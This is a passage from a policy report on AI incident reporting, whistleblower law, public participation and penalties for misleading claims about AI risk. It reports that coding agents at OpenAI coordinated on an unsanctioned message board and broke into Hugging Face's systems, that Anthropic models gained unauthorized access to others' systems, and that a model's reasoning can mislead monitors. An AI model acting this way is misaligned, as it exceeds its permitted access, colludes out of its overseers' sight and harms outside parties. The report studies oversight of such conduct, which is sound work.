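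A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since nobody learns anything about a model from a stolen laptop. The legislature could instead add one category of reportable incident, in which a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's systems. That category would have covered all four of Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Even OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked for it to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

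The European rules might have covered more incidents, though lawyers still disagree about whether the EU Act applies to tests that take place before a model goes on the market. The Code gives companies five days to report serious cyberattacks, so Anthropic would have had until 29 July to report the three incidents it found on 24 July. If the incidents qualified under state rules, the deadline would have been 27 July in New York and 8 August in California.

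### Six days at OpenAI

On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident, and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR had worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, or at most 18 working days between them. METR's study of Anthropic's research pace took more than seven times as long.

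The investigators could read the agents' reasoning and see how the agents worked together. About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Redwood Research adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI named in its first disclosure, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. An unreleased model accounted for most of it, so outsiders could have learned little about the incident from a public test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

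Nearly all the data came from the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents were using such message boards during training as early as May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators had agreed to study only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failures went, or whether the company investigated and repaired them properly.

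According to the statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except what the investigators pointed out. This makes the account of the agents more credible, but the agreed scope excluded the questions that test OpenAI's claims about its own conduct. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked what OpenAI knew and when, since it apparently had warning signs for weeks and carried on as before.

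OpenAI's technical report supplies some of the missing information. In it, OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognized the attack as unsafe, and promises a stronger, centralized process for responding to incidents. Both statements come from the company whose conduct is in question. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, and his office can go to court to seek records that OpenAI might prefer not to show invited outsiders.

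METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks at first, can be extended, and isn't limited to the period of the incidents. The Decoder reported that METR also wants companies to log every case in which an agent clearly defies its developers or users, and to submit the worst cases to a deeper investigation of why the agent acted as it did. An investigator who can see the whole log can choose which cases to examine, rather than seeing only those the company had to admit to.

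### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same crash on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration then began to collect reports of near misses. Pilots had little reason to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA has run the system since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA removes the names, warns the authorities of urgent hazards and publishes the accounts in a database that anyone can search. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the fine or suspension, unless the case involves an accident or a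 crime.

The system gets people to report candidly by promising that their reports won't be used to punish them, and the public can still read about the hazards. AI companies could use a similar system to report a model's failed attempt to leave its test environment, or a filter found switched off before anyone exploited it. Competitors could then check their own systems for the same weakness. California's 2025 expert report suggested a public registry of AI incidents similar to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel.

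But anonymity is much harder to provide in AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same landing approach, while only a handful of companies run hundreds of agents in one training job. To hide the company, the body that collects the reports would have to remove most of the details that make an incident instructive. Voluntary reports also can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet.

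The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents and publishes its findings, including the airline's name. A similar division between public reports on accidents and confidential reports on near misses would suit AI. If a model breaks into a real company, the developer should publish that, as Anthropic and OpenAI eventually did. If a safeguard stops the model first, the developer would probably disclose more in a confidential report to a body that can't fine it. California instead keeps reports of disasters confidential and doesn't require developers to report near misses.

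Some organizations publish near misses. METR (2026) described two attempts by outsiders to get into its systems. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its infrastructure and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds other companies' secrets takes a risk by disclosing such attacks, though its clients would presumably be angrier if they learned of them from someone else.

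### When it pays not to look

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. A developer that never searches its logs will discover very few, so the law could favor companies that don't look. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents in a year. One searches everything and finds 16, while the other checks a few samples and finds 2. If both report honestly, the careful company will report eight times as many incidents and look more dangerous.

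Anthropic's experience makes this a realistic worry. A company whose lawyers had advised against searching for break-ins would have had a quieter summer.

The EU deals with part of the problem by making providers keep track of serious incidents as well as report them. SB 53 is weaker, but it requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents and to follow that procedure. If the procedure includes a monthly search of the logs, a developer that skips the search breaks the law. A company can avoid this duty by promising less, so the state would do better to set a minimum for which logs to keep, how long to keep them, and how much of them to search.

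Regulators should also ask companies how large their search was when they report a number of incidents. A company that reports zero incidents after reading 500 transcripts has shown almost nothing about how rare incidents are. Anthropic's count of four is much more informative because the company also described its search: a first scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, and an AI model reviewed those more closely.

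An outside evaluator could test how well a company finds incidents by planting staged ones. If the company finds 15 of 20, it catches about 75 percent. If it also finds 6 real ones, the true number is probably around 8. This estimate will be too low if the staged incidents are easier to spot than real ones, which is likely for a model whose own reasoning misleads the monitor. Even so, the test would give the company a reason to look harder, because finding the planted incidents would count in its favor.

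Treating companies leniently when they find and promptly report an incident would also help, as it does with pilots. Concealed incidents shouldn't qualify, and companies should still be penalized for late or false notices about them.

### What staff may report, and to whom

If a company decides not to look for a risk, its staff will often know. For example, the fictional company that makes Model K never published the test that went badly, and its internal messages may show why.

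Suppose the company is in California and an engineer takes those messages to the attorney general. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the engineer could reasonably believe that the messages reveal a violation. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a gain, because before SB 53, misleading statements about AI safety usually broke no law that an employee could cite.

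An engineer who warns of a danger has less protection if the company has broken no rule. SB 53 protects warnings about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, but only when they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That could cover much of the security staff or only part of the safety team, depending on how broadly it is read. San Francisco Public Press reported that last-minute amendments narrowed the definition and left out most people who work for AI companies.

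The law doesn't protect contractors or evaluators from other organizations. This is a large gap, since companies often hire contractors to attack their models, and an embedded evaluator may see more than most employees do. The law protects employees who report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a responsible colleague, but not those who tell a journalist. But the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no one has broken the law.

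Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The person who reports gets monthly updates on the company's response, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. The channel can get a problem fixed quickly without exposing secrets, but in a team of six, colleagues may guess who wrote an anonymous message. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees may use the channel in good faith, but are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. An employee who reports an honest hunch could therefore follow the procedure and still lose a retaliation case.

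If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard is probably the law's best protection. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

In Europe, staff can go directly to the AI Office, which opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and follow up on their reports. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former employees, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but European law would probably offer little help if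 they were fired.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, could close that gap for Americans. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of substantial dangers to public safety even when no law has been broken. Workers who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to take those rights away. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

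## Input from the people affected

Employees can report what happens inside an AI company, but they rarely see how its systems affect people outside. Someone whose job application or welfare payment depends on an AI system may notice a harm that nobody thought to test for. Many such people's experiences can show how the system performs in real use. The people affected can also say which risks they are willing to accept, which tests cannot establish.

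In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The results of the company's usual tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it. Users complained within days, and the company withdrew the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI promised to add tests for this behavior to its release process.

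### Four forms of input

People affected by an AI system can give their views before it goes into use, help design its tests, complain about harm or appeal a decision afterwards, or be given the power to block it.

| Form | What people can do | How it changes the company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before deployment | Name harms, ask questions and object | Not at all, unless the company changes the system or has to answer in public |
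| Participation in designing tests | Choose which groups to compare and which errors matter most | "The system is fair" becomes a claim about particular groups and errors |
| Complaint and appeal | Report a harm, or have a person reconsider a decision | A confirmed case disproves a claim that the harm doesn't happen |
| Power to block | Refuse to let the system go into use | The company has to persuade people who can say no |

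An appeal may correct a decision about one person, but the company may learn nothing from it unless somebody collects the results of appeals. If reviewers overturn 40 of 100 appealed decisions, the company can hardly claim that its system is reliable in such cases. The error rate across all decisions is probably lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

People affected by a system rarely have the power to block it, but in some workplaces they do. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which represents the staff, before introducing software that monitors them. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

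### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, an algorithm to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Until then, caseworkers had made this choice. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, but they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with real problems.

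In the autumn of 2021, the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022, the council told the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered some variables discriminatory, including year of birth. It also objected to the lack of democratic control and to processing so much personal data to find so few irregularities.

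The council said only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. This is consistent with the city's own figures, since caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of cases and more than half of investigations found nothing. At that rate, the city would have to score 1,600 applicants to find about 48 cases of fraud. The council thought this intrusion was out of proportion to the problem, and a more accurate model would not resolve that objection.

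Amsterdam removed age and some other variables, then went ahead. Its tests compared how often people in different groups were suspected without good reason. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. The journalists obtained them by having the city run their analyses on its data.

| Process | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
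|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, tested on recent applications | Men; people without Dutch citizenship, by 30 percent; people with a non-Western nationality, by almost 100 percent |
| Model after the city adjusted its training data | Men, with almost no gap left by nationality |
| Adjusted model in the live pilot, 2023 | Women, by 22 percent, and Dutch nationals |

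The city adjusted the model by reweighting past cases in training according to the applicant's nationality and the outcome. This worked on the earlier applications, but the bias returned in the opposite direction when the model scored nearly 1,600 new ones.

The journalists found that in the pilot, the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was barely better at picking out applications with problems. According to the city's research platform, however, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, though the bias analysis was inconclusive. The small number of applications may partly explain why the analysis was inconclusive. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the gap would be about 22 percent. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time even if the model treated both groups equally.

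Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, which had approved the project. According to the research platform, citizen participation played a crucial role. It did in the choice of variables, but the council's advice alone had not stopped the project 20 months earlier.

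The city could also have involved the council in designing the tests. It had to choose a definition of fairness, and different definitions gave different answers about whether the model was biased. In one set of test data, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch ones, so it looked biased against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the Dutch ones, so by this measure it looked biased against Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications have real problems, a model that makes mistakes generally can't satisfy every definition at once.

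The city chose to equalize the share of each group that it wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is reasonable, but people who have been investigated know more about that burden than data scientists do.

Council members might also have suggested other groups to compare. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that the adjustment for nationality had widened this gap. The city had not looked at parents. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, so someone on the council would probably have thought of single mothers.

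After the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased. Van der Vliet said the Participation Council had always considered the old process discriminatory. The city measured that bias only because it needed a baseline for the algorithm, and it has repeatedly postponed the report it promised on the bias. The city discontinued the Participation Council as of 2024.

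### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, relies more on the people affected. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report employers that don't. A job applicant can report an employer only after learning that it used such a tool.

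For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each, to see how much an applicant could find out. After checking the students' findings and contacting the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

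Employers with missing reports may still have obeyed the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' survey said it did not. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can see that a report is missing but can't tell whether the employer was required to produce one.

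The audits that employers did publish were mostly favorable. An audit compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the impact ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that American employers commonly use as a warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below this level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers may therefore have published mainly the favorable results.

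The city waited for complaints, but Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her department had not received a significant number. She also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The auditors made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 percent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

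An invented example shows why the number of complaints can be a poor measure of how many people are affected. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs through unaudited tools, 5 percent of them find out, and a tenth of those call the city to complain. That makes 50 calls, and if 75 percent are misdirected, about a dozen reach the department. An official who sees only those dozen may wrongly conclude that the law is working.

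The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it did have this power.

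The department may now do more. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. A useful first step would be to ask a random sample of employers which tools they use and why they think the law does or doesn't apply, because even a better hotline can't get those answers from applicants.

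### Attorneys general against OpenAI

People who use a chatbot at least know that they are using one, so they or their families can connect a harm to the product. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits over alleged harms are also pending.

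OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Even the best protections in the industry could still fail some children, so this response doesn't show whether the company's assurances were accurate. The allegations don't show this either, and a court applying consumer-protection law would have to examine what ChatGPT told particular users, what OpenAI knew and what it had promised.

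Most of these harms fall outside the risk assessments that frontier developers publish. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts thousands of casualties as severe harm. A teenager's suicide is far below that level, and below the thresholds for most formal incident notices. The company's thresholds for biology and cybersecurity do not address the danger it was taken to court over.

A general assurance of safety is also hard to interpret when a product has so many users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. If the chatbot responded badly to only 1 percent of them, it would fail 12,000 people a week. Complaints can't show whether the true failure rate is 1 percent or 0.01 percent, but they can prompt the company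 to measure it. Also in October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

### What Canada and the EU require

Two legal forms make organizations think about affected people before they use an AI system, but neither gives those people a vote.

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, its data, the decision and the possible effects on people. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. The department must publish the result and tell people how to challenge a decision.

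The questionnaire also asks whom the department has consulted inside and outside government. Consultation earns points for reducing risk, even if everyone consulted objected. Many other measures earn points too, and if a department earns at least 80 percent of the total available, the system's impact score drops by 15 percent. A system that scored 55 percent would then fall from the third level, where a person must make the final decision, to the second, where the system may decide alone.

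Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The duty also covers private organizations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe:

- how, how long and how often they will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
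- how people will oversee it
- what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The organization must send its results to the national supervisory authority. The Act mentions consultation only in its non-binding preamble, which says organizations could involve representatives of the affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. The duty was set to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to as late as December 2027.

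Smart Check would probably have needed such an assessment, because the Act treats systems that help decide who gets welfare as high-risk. Most private employers would not need one for a hiring tool, although the Act also treats those tools as high-risk. Both forms apply to organizations that use AI, so OpenAI or Anthropic can release a new model without completing either.

### Objections to public input

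A company can consult people after it has already decided what to do. Amsterdam went ahead with its pilot over the Participation Council's objections, and told the elected city council about it only in the month the pilot was due to start. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported it. If he was right, further meetings about the system's variables were pointless, because the disagreement was over whether to build the system at all.

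A company can make its consultation more credible by holding it before the decision, publishing the advice in full and answering each objection in writing. Readers could then compare the warnings the company rejected with what happened later. Only giving the people consulted the power to block a decision would make the company follow good advice, but they may use that power to keep out a system that is fairer than what they have now.

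Critics also question whether the participants represent anyone but themselves. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients and a council of up to 15 people, some of them professional advocates. Whether participants are typical matters less when they report harms, because even an atypical parent can show that a system treats parents unfairly.

A small panel can easily miss a harm. If a harm affects 5 percent of recipients, a panel of 15 chosen at random has only a 54 percent chance of including anyone who has experienced it, compared with 95 percent for a panel of 60. The choice of participants matters much more when the panel is judging which risks are acceptable, because volunteers may care about the issue far more than most people do. Selecting participants at random and paying them for their time would help, though people could still refuse to take part.

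Public input is hardest to defend when the risk is a rare catastrophe. Nobody has lived through an AI-enabled pandemic, and a chatbot user can't tell from experience whether a model could help someone start one. Even people who see a warning sign may not recognize it. Any of Anthropic's contractors who noticed an unusually frank answer while the biology filters were off had no obvious reason to think a filter should have stopped it.

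People outside the company can still help to decide how much risk is too much. Anthropic gives the example of a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19. Biologists and engineers are no better qualified than anyone else to judge whether faster research or cheaper software would be worth that risk. Many of the people who would bear it never use AI, so a panel of customers would be the wrong group to ask. A well-chosen panel might accept a chance of at most one in 1,000, but it would have no way to check a company's claim to be below that limit.

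## Penalties for materially false statements

People who can't check a company's claim have to rely on the company to tell the truth. The law can encourage honesty by punishing false statements, but an authority first has to prove that a statement was false or misleading, that it mattered and that the company has no valid excuse. This is hard to prove when the statement is an opinion about risk. In California, even the largest fine for a false statement is small compared with what an AI company might gain by making it.

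### From a statement to a sanction

Suppose the invented company that makes Model K publishes this:

> We believe the risk that Model K will contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack is very low. In our tests, it broke into only 2 of 40 simulated business networks.

Both numbers are accurate, but the company leaves out its unfinished longer test, in which the model could process more text. In that test, the model broke into 4 of 12 networks, or 33 percent, which is above the company's threshold of 20 percent.

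| Step | What has to happen | The statement about Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The company makes a claim that the law covers | It published a claim about catastrophic risk |
| Falsity | The claim is untrue, or misleads because of what it leaves out | The count is true, but the missing test may make the whole statement misleading |
| Materiality | A reasonable reader would consider the point important | Probably, since 33 percent is above the company's own threshold |
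| State of mind | The company was as much at fault as the law requires, which may be not at all | This depends on why the company left the test out |
| Detection | Somebody finds out | Outsiders learn of the test only if a regulator asks or an employee speaks up |
| Proof | The evidence convinces a court | Test logs can prove the omission, but the reason for it takes messages or testimony |
| Sanction | A court or authority imposes a fine, a correction or damages | At most $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 |

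A company is held liable only if the case against it succeeds at every step, so the chances multiply. If there is a 50 percent chance that somebody discovers the longer test, and a 60 percent chance that an authority then proves its case, the company faces a 30 percent chance of liability.

Under American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important, even if it is not conclusive. The longer test was too small to settle the matter, but a bank deciding whether to give Model K access to its network would surely want to know about it. SB 53 does not define "materially". A buyer, a state official and a person who never uses AI might care about different facts, so a court would have to decide whose decisions count.

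Evidence of a company's reasons usually has to come from its own files or staff, and staff can be punished for providing it. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One said they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies.

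### When an opinion misleads

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) concerns statements that a company presents as its belief. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing-home residents, wrote in the registration statement it filed to sell shares that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued, alleging that Omnicare had taken illegal kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares then sued as well. The funds did not accuse Omnicare of lying, and did not need to, because Section 11 of the Securities Act makes companies liable for false or misleading registration statements regardless of intent.

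The Court decided that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" admits some doubt. But an opinion can still break the law in three ways:

- The speaker doesn't actually hold it.
- It contains a false supporting fact. For example, an executive says she believes her televisions are the sharpest on the market because of a patented technology, and the company has no such technology.
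- The speaker leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

The omission rule matters most for claims about AI risk. The Court's example is a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful." Investors will assume that the company looked into the question properly, so the sentence could mislead them if the company never consulted a lawyer or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. But the company doesn't have to mention every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, the company can leave out the junior lawyer's doubt, even if it later proves right. Readers must also consider hedges and surrounding text, and they can expect more research behind a precise opinion than behind a general one.

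Readers of the statement about Model K would probably assume that "very low" fairly reflected all of the company's important tests. An unfavorable result above the company's own threshold looks more like contrary advice from its lawyers than like one junior lawyer's doubts. The company could have avoided most of the problem by adding a sentence saying that the model had done better in a longer, unfinished test. If one tester had merely found the 40 networks unrealistic, the company could probably have left that out.

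The Court also drew on an older principle that an opinion implies more about the underlying facts when the speaker knows things the listener can't find out. AI companies are usually in that position. But the decision interprets only one section of securities law, and a California court could apply SB 53 differently.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the outcome but thought the omission rule went too far. In his view, people who rely on an expert's opinion assume only that the expert did as much checking as the expert considered adequate. If courts ask whether the checking was objectively adequate, anyone who loses money on a wrong opinion can claim afterwards that it wasn't. This objection has more force for AI than for legal advice, because AI evaluators still disagree about how to test a model, while lawyers broadly agree on how to check a contract. Better testing standards would also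 help courts, because judges could compare a company's work with them.

An honest mistake is harder to judge than a hidden test. When Anthropic rated a risk as "very low" in February 2026, it did not know that its biology filters were off for contractors, so it could not have disclosed this. A court applying the reasoning in *Omnicare* would have to ask whether readers would expect a company to check its filters on every platform before publishing such a rating, a question nobody has yet brought to court.

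### California's ban and its exception

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. It also prohibits developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety framework, as the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2025) explains. Neither ban is limited to the documents the law requires, so a statement in a blog post or interview could also violate it.

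AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows civil penalties only against the larger developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but owes no penalty under SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a misled customer or rival can only complain. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. A false sentence repeated in a system card, a risk report and a blog post might count as one violation or three.

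A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Staff who sincerely believed that Model K was safe could still lose this protection if they had ignored the longer test. The company would probably argue that the test was unfinished and that few attackers would process so much text. That argument would be weak if its staff knew that an attempt cost less than €200, as the European experts calculated in the earlier example. The exception is therefore fairer than it may sound, because it protects people who were careful but turned out to be wrong, and not those who avoided checking.

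Lawmakers weakened the bill in the summer of 2025. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July had no good-faith exception and left the size of the penalty open. In September, the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the new exception among the changes lawmakers had made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

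SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at a share of the cost of the computing power used to train a model: 10 percent for a first offense and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $500 million on computing power would have risked up to $50 million the first time and up to $150 million after that. These penalties were for causing harm or an imminent danger, not for false statements, but they show that lawmakers had considered a penalty that grows with the size of the project.

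New York's RAISE Act will also penalize large developers for false statements, with a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### SB 53's first year

California had announced no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had publicly alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the High threshold for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI said the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

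According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company must adopt a safety plan of its choosing, follow it and communicate honestly about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

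This dispute is about what OpenAI promised and whether it kept the promise, so settling it doesn't require measuring a catastrophic risk. But unclear wording makes a violation harder to prove, since the company can say it interpreted its own rules in good faith. That gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Breaking a framework and falsely claiming to have followed it are separate violations of SB 53, so an authority that proved both could seek at least two penalties, though two would total at most $2 million.

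Attorney General Rob Bonta has since gone further in another case, serving OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office is investigating the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", but he has not publicly tied the case to SB 53's ban on false statements.

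Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But the ban on false statements could still matter, because a company that doesn't have to report an incident must still tell the truth if it describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Documents obtained through the subpoena could show whether OpenAI's public assurances matched what its staff knew. Duball reports that OpenAI has also notified 100 outside organizations about misaligned activity by its models, which gives investigators many more events to compare with those assurances.

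### Fines in the European Union

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, refused access to a model, ignored an order to reduce a risk, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information.

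The fine for bad answers is probably the easiest to apply, because the Commission chooses the question and can ask for facts, such as a list of every cyber test the company ran in the past year, instead of an opinion about how high the risk is. In the earlier example, Model K's developer admitted to its longer test when the AI Office asked for such a list. If it had left the test out, the Commission could have fined it for an incomplete answer without deciding whether "very low" was a reasonable opinion of the risk.

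The rule on answers doesn't cover what a company tells the public. A provider could give the Commission the full list and still publish only the favorable test. The Commission might then find that the provider had broken another duty, such as the duty to assess systemic risks, but it could not fine the provider for a misleading answer. California broadly bans misleading public statements but has few ways to question a company before a lawsuit. For a company that operates in both places, the two sets of rules work better together than either does alone, provided that the two authorities can share what they learn.

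The Commission has not yet fined any company under these powers. If it does, the company can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### American rules that predate AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices in almost any industry. Under its long-standing definition, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show intent. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so it can't advertise an accuracy rate and run the test later.

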